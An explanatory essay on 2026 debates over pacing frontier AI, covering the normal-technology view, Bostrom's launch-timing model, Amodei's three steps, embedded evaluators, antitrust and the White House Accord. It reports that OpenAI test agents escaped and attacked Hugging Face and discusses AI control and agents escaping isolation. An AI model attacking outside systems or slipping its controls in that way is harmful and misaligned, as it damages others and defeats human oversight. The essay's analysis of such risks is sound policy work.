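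Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the attack. We could call the test a deployment, since the agents were running on real servers. The principle would then still hold, but it would no longer be reassuring, because no slow adoption came before the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that regulators were right to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it, but a rule about AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied to OpenAI's test.

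Slow adoption still limits what an escaped system could do. If a power grid doesn't run on AI, a hostile AI system would have to break in, and ordinary security may stop it. Hugging Face shut its attackers out within days. Slow adoption also gives people more time to notice the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI would still run into limits in the outside world, such as the time it takes to test a drug on patients. But such limits do much less to slow AI research, because much of it consists of experiments on computers, where a failed attempt costs money but hurts nobody. In that respect AI research is more like chess than driving, although large experiments are far slower and more expensive than games of chess.

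### How they answered the incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published a long response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security experts that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that as agents become more capable, people will be able to control them only by investing enough in better methods.

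This is more cautious than the guide of a year earlier, in which they wrote that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. They are now "cautiously optimistic", provided companies and governments make the right investments. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on control, usable tools based on it, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools.

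They even describe standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier", the phrase Amodei had used that month. Such standards could slow a company by making it finish its safety work before moving ahead, without a government having to decide how capable a model may be. Many people who fear superintelligence would also support these standards but doubt they are enough.

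### Common ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. The two groups later looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed and found none, though readers often treat the two works as opposites. They published their shared views in Asterisk in late 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

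The statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology, or nearly so, until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. When the statement appeared, members of the *AI 2027* group had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

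They also agree that alignment is unsolved, so developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not rely on alignment as their last line of defence. Both groups think that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that the public should learn about capability trends quickly. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report went against that last recommendation, although METR published its estimate of the pace of improvement.

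Because the two groups expected such similar things before 2029, the events of the next few years may not show which of them is right, though they could show that both were wrong. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If Christiano is right about what AI achieved in mathematics in October 2026, both were too cautious, at least about mathematics.

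### Whether the cure concentrates power

Others object that the remedies for AI risk would be more dangerous than the risk. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their companies from competition. He thought that if campaigns warning of extinction succeeded, a few companies would end up controlling AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. LeCun's employer also had an interest, since Meta was then giving away its models and stood to lose if that were restricted.

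The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford a licence that a small rival can't. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and the suspicion doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give similar warnings, or why Coxon resigned from Anthropic to give his.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a newer version of the objection in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others from doing the same, which would increase its lead. He proposed that anyone who really wanted to slow self-improving AI should let everyone except the company with the top model use that model to build better ones.

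The frontier could still advance under this rule, because the second-best company could use the top model to overtake the leader, and the next company could then use the new leader's model to do the same. Howard was therefore wrong to write that the frontier would, by definition, stop advancing. The rule would stop a leading company from using its lead to get further ahead, but it might not slow the race.

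Spreading AI widely carries a risk that LeCun and Howard's argument leaves out. In Gan's model, a race becomes more dangerous as more companies join it. With fewer companies the race is less dangerous, but each company holds more power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also fear concentrated power, call this tension inescapable. They favour open models for now, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to contain. On the other side, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that limiting the pace of AI development gives some group a way to steer everyone's future. He thinks this is a reason to design the limits well, not to do without them.

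### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

People would also die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing could save many who would otherwise die in later years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, but without which they will eventually die of the disease.

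Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching gives people a longer expected life than never launching when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

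This holds for any risk below about 97%. A 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of 1,400 years average out to 700 years, far more than 40.

Waiting may be better still if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and halves with each year of research, and that one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, the results are:

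| Launch | Risk that everyone dies | Share of today's people still alive to benefit | Average years of life left, counted from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 100% | 1,120 |
| After 1 year | 10% | 98% | 1,230 |
| After 2 years | 5% | 95% | 1,267 |
| After 3 years | 2.5% | 93% | 1,269 |
| After 4 years | 1.3% | 90% | 1,255 |
| After 10 years | 0.02% | 78% | 1,099 |

The best time to launch is after about two and a half years. By then, another year of research would prevent fewer deaths from AI than the number of ordinary deaths that would occur during that year. If the risk fell by only 1% of its value each year, it would be best to launch at once, since waiting would barely reduce it. Bostrom finds that the longest delays make sense when safety improves fairly slowly, but fast enough to be worth waiting for.

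In many versions of the model, he favors developers reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. This resembles the objection to Christiano that researchers might learn more from a later pause. The plan requires that developers can still pause once they reach AGI, which Christiano doubts.

### Replies to Bostrom

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. When Bostrom introduced the paper on an online forum, he wrote that other important factors would matter in deciding which timeline is best overall. The most important is probably future generations. In the example, waiting ten years is worse for today's people than launching immediately, but it raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 99.98%. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future would gladly accept that delay. Bostrom argued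 in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view.

People alive today care about more than the length of their own lives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone replying agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but noted that concern for elderly parents favours haste.

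The statistician Olle Häggström calls the paper accelerationist, and in *Full speed ahead* he says he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's calculation would give him more reason to hurry than the average person, but he still rejects it.

The 97% also depends heavily on the benefits being enormous and on people valuing distant years as much as near ones. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. If people discounted the future by 3% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 44%, even with the 1,400 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would also weaken the case for haste, because if new treatments still needed decades of trials, many of the people Bostrom hopes to save would die before the treatments arrived. Both arguments oppose a long halt, but it is hard to accept both in full.

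The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent and competition. A patient consents to an operation, and a surgeon has no reason to rush to beat another surgeon. Bostrom's model calculates the best launch date for people as a whole, but companies in a race would choose the actual date. In Gan's model, those companies move much faster than even their shared interest would justify.

### What would change their minds

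Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, or if organisations adopt AI for dangerous tasks too quickly for regulators to respond. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's success at raising money for charity wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give willingly.

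Proponents of the normal-technology view say a new technical breakthrough should not cast doubt on their theory, because the theory is about what happens after a breakthrough. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is therefore not enough to count against it. The theory would be weakened if the pace kept doubling despite the outside limits that proponents expect to slow it down.

The *AI 2027* team did not say in the joint statement what would change their minds. After publishing the scenario, they moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, which shows that they can change their minds. Their reasoning suggests that their main argument would be wrong if AI did nearly all of a leading company's research and progress still didn't accelerate much.

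LeCun and Howard would have reason to reconsider if a small group used an open model to cause a disaster that defenders with the same model couldn't prevent. Their opponents should worry if licensing rules drove out small developers without slowing the largest companies.

The dispute over Bostrom's argument depends partly on how much researchers would learn during a pause. If a year's delay made AI no safer, the case for waiting longer would be much weaker, but if the risk kept falling steeply, Bostrom's own model would favour waiting until it was low. The dispute also depends on how much the people who might live after us should count, which no observation could settle.

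## The attempts of 2026 to slow the frontier

A company could use Bostrom's model to estimate a good date for launching superintelligence and still feel pressure to launch sooner. A rival might take the lead, other companies might cheat without being noticed, investors might object, and China might catch up. In 2026, employees, company heads and governments proposed several plans for slowing or supervising frontier AI. Each plan would relieve only some of these pressures.

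### The employees' letter

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by a later count. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society may need more time, but every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all down at once.

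They ask only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. Like Christiano, they want the means of slowing down to be built first. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, or specify what would show that the time had come.

The letter may change what companies expect of one another, though it removes none of the pressures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Such knowledge could matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. Signatures won't help if the danger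 seems low enough that companies would race whatever they expected of each other.

Geoffrey Irving might point out that some of the signatories could slow their own companies without waiting for a government. Schulman partly agrees, since he wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

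He would let companies keep training models, but he wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, which is a guess, two years of safety research would cut the later hazard to about 13% of what it would otherwise have been.

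| Step | What would happen | Pressure it would relieve |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's | Doubt about whether rivals keep their promises |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace | Fear that a domestic rival will take the lead |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Fear that China will take the lead |

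Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Evaluators alone do not slow anyone down, but they would make a limit on the pace of development easier to enforce if one existed.

Other company heads responded within a day. Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession for a company than accepting a limit on its speed.

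Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But he also describes them as unwilling to slow down without assurance that rivals won't take advantage, which is an easier problem to solve. If companies would hold back once they trusted one another, good evaluators might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would still race even if it knew its rival was slowing down, so it would also need to face a penalty for racing.

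Investors are another obstacle to a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay appeared. A limit on every company would reassure investors who fear losing to a rival, but not those who bought shares expecting the whole industry to grow quickly. Martin adds that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the wider economy. That gives the government a reason to resist a slowdown too.

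### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that this arrangement is separate from METR's study of the company's pace.

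CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None reported |
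| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

When METR studied Anthropic's pace, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. Now Anthropic can only redact information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic counts information about its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, so evidence of its pace could still stay secret.

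Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Independence is the hardest to guarantee, because the companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though CNA adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But no law stops Anthropic from ending METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

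Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took about 27 person-weeks, so six people doing nothing else could complete about 11 such studies in a year. They could examine the most important questions but not watch every training run.

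Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of employee-like access has only partly survived, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators could still shorten the time a company can break an agreement unnoticed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the length of that time can decide whether the agreement holds. But there would first have to be an agreement, and evaluators would have to be inside every leading company.

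### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

An agreement between AI companies to slow development might be illegal, because US competition law bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to use older products, much as they would if two carmakers agreed not to release new cars. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

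Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust law. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 because the law doesn't allow rivals to defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The argument for pacing AI comes close to that claim.

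Courts have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to solve the problem. AI companies could likewise use meetings about safety to delay expensive precautions or to avoid competing for customers.

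Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and joint standards instead of automatically condemning them. He thinks the law can distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers pause similar work. They resume only when they have adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organise this:

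- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause.
- They hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires them to pause.

The two versions that rely on agreements between companies carry the greatest legal risk. A company that pauses because a statute requires it to has not conspired with anyone, and US law generally protects rivals who campaign together for a new law. So employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can safely join in asking the government to limit the pace of AI development, but their employers might break the law by agreeing on a limit themselves.

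### The White House Accord

The US government offered its own plan on 29 September. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives its text, which commits each company to four layers of control and audit:

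1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the others and oversees the repairs.

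The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a standard way of testing models. The accord also puts no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

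Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because, in his model, each company gains as much from an extra month's lead after signing as it did before. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Gan replies that this would make the layers binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

The audits could make companies safer at a given speed, but Gan finds that racing companies would go faster in response, which would undo part of the gain. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and companies kept their present speed, the risk in his baseline would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would respond to the lower risk by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Under a common speed rule, the same improvement in safety research would reduce the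 risk to 4.9%.

The model does not cover how well the monitoring works, and the accord may help most there. A team responsible for checking every control might have told OpenAI's leaders about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Such checks would reduce accidents caused by poor organisation even if the race continued. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so rivals can't use them to find out who is speeding up.

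### What the law already requires

The European Union has the strongest binding powers over frontier models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

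These powers could reduce the reward for a hasty release, because a company that finished first with an unsafe model might be unable to sell it in Europe. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

American states have focused on transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who warn about dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with them as a transparency measure that Anthropic supported.

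The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, though start-ups dispute that this spares them extra work. The threshold protects small firms, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, however capable its models were. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

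Companies also write the frameworks they have to publish, so the public can see what a company has promised, but the company can choose to promise less. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own safety policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this legal version is weaker and contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally.

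### What Congress might add

By November 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, outlined one that would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. In June, Amodei had called for a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

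One kind of speed limit is a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next. Suppose a company's pace doubles with each new model, so that its next three steps would take six months, three months and six weeks. If it had to keep using the previous model during each wait, it would work at half speed and so lose half the waiting time. The 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's recommended range would lengthen the three steps from ten and a half months to about 15, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add only three weeks. The longer wait would give evaluators time to examine each model before it helped to build another, though neither wait would stop the acceleration.

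Congress has also argued over *preemption*, a federal law's power to override state laws. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws could not get even 50 votes in the Senate, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Transformer preferred a narrower deal, in which Congress would set safety rules for frontier AI and override state laws only on the subjects those rules cover.

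Anthropic's position has been unclear. A draft bill that leaked from the company in 2026 would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Calvin complained that the bill also seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. But in his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Such a law would restrain Anthropic more than the leaked bill would have.

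A federal speed limit would relieve companies' fear of losing to an American rival, and they could obey it without breaking competition law. Their fear of losing to China would remain, and Amodei wants to address it through tighter chip controls and talks with Beijing.

### Why opponents don't want to slow down

Trump's main objection is that the United States would lose the race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's call with his claim that whoever wins AI wins. The objection is a good reason to refuse to slow down alone if the winner gains a lasting advantage and the American lead is too short to give any of it up. It is a weaker objection to a limit that China also accepts. By 20 November, Trump was promising "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, so he may have come to see the difference.

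On a podcast in January 2026, Huang said that constant messages about the end of the world were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. In Paris in June 2025, he had accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and said that safe development should happen in the open.

Huang is right that some technical progress improves safety. A model that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to delete a customer's files by accident. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they were capable and persistent, and a better model of the same kind might have done more damage. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer of them if they slowed down.

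Zuckerberg thinks each company can manage its own risks. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He called the White House Accord, which rests on the same idea, "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). His approach works for risks that a company can see and has reason to prevent, but it does little about a risk that falls mainly on others, and Meta's delay does not protect anyone from a model built by xAI.

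Other critics distrust the companies that call for restraint. Many suspect that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale, since a technology powerful enough to be frightening also sounds valuable. Calvin lists actions that are hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". In Gan's model, a limit that slows every company equally leaves each one's chance of winning the same, so the leader gives up very little.

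In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Amodei on the grounds that he argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept doing so as Anthropic caught up. That is good evidence that he sincerely wants rules. It is weaker evidence that his call to slow down is sincere, because by Amodei's own account he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when Anthropic was behind. The models and the evidence have changed since then, which gives him a reason to change his mind, but the timing also suits his company.

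His motives matter less if the rules are good. Other people can design a limit that doesn't favour the leader, for example by letting companies below the frontier continue at full speed until they catch up. The leaders would then lose something by slowing down, and Gan's model suggests they would resist such a rule much more strongly.

### When biologists paused

Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment.

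In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and adding DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, academic researchers complied.

About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could resume in ordinary laboratories, while riskier work would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They thought a few experiments should not go ahead. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it paid. It began relaxing the rules within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was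 safe.

Several conditions made this possible, and most of them are missing for AI:

| What helped | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers gave the warning | Berg and his colleagues | Present: the July letter |
| Little money depended on being first | The main prize was scientific credit | Missing: leading companies expect to be worth over $1 trillion |
| Someone could enforce the rules | The NIH could withdraw grants | Mostly missing: private investors pay, and want growth |
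| Researchers could separate the risky work | They could name the experiments to postpone | Mostly missing: one training run can produce both useful and dangerous abilities |
| Safeguards were within reach | Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria | Missing: nobody can reliably align models, and agents have escaped isolation |
| The pause could be short | About seven months | Uncertain: Amodei wants an extra year or two |

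Berg thought money made the biggest difference. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many researchers now worked for companies that put commercial interests first. The signatories of the July letter did speak publicly, but they still need their employers or a government to act.

The NIH had power over researchers because they needed its grants. Private investors fund AI companies, but the companies need large data centres and advanced chips just as much, so requiring a licence to use these, as Aguirre proposes, could give a regulator similar power. No regulator can supply an equivalent of the weakened bacteria, however, because no one has yet invented a dependable way to contain or align frontier models.

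At about the time of the pause, the Soviet Union began a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Western scientists held back partly because they did not know they had a rival. The American and Chinese governments both know they have one, so they are unlikely to accept a pause in AI without a way to check that the other side is complying.
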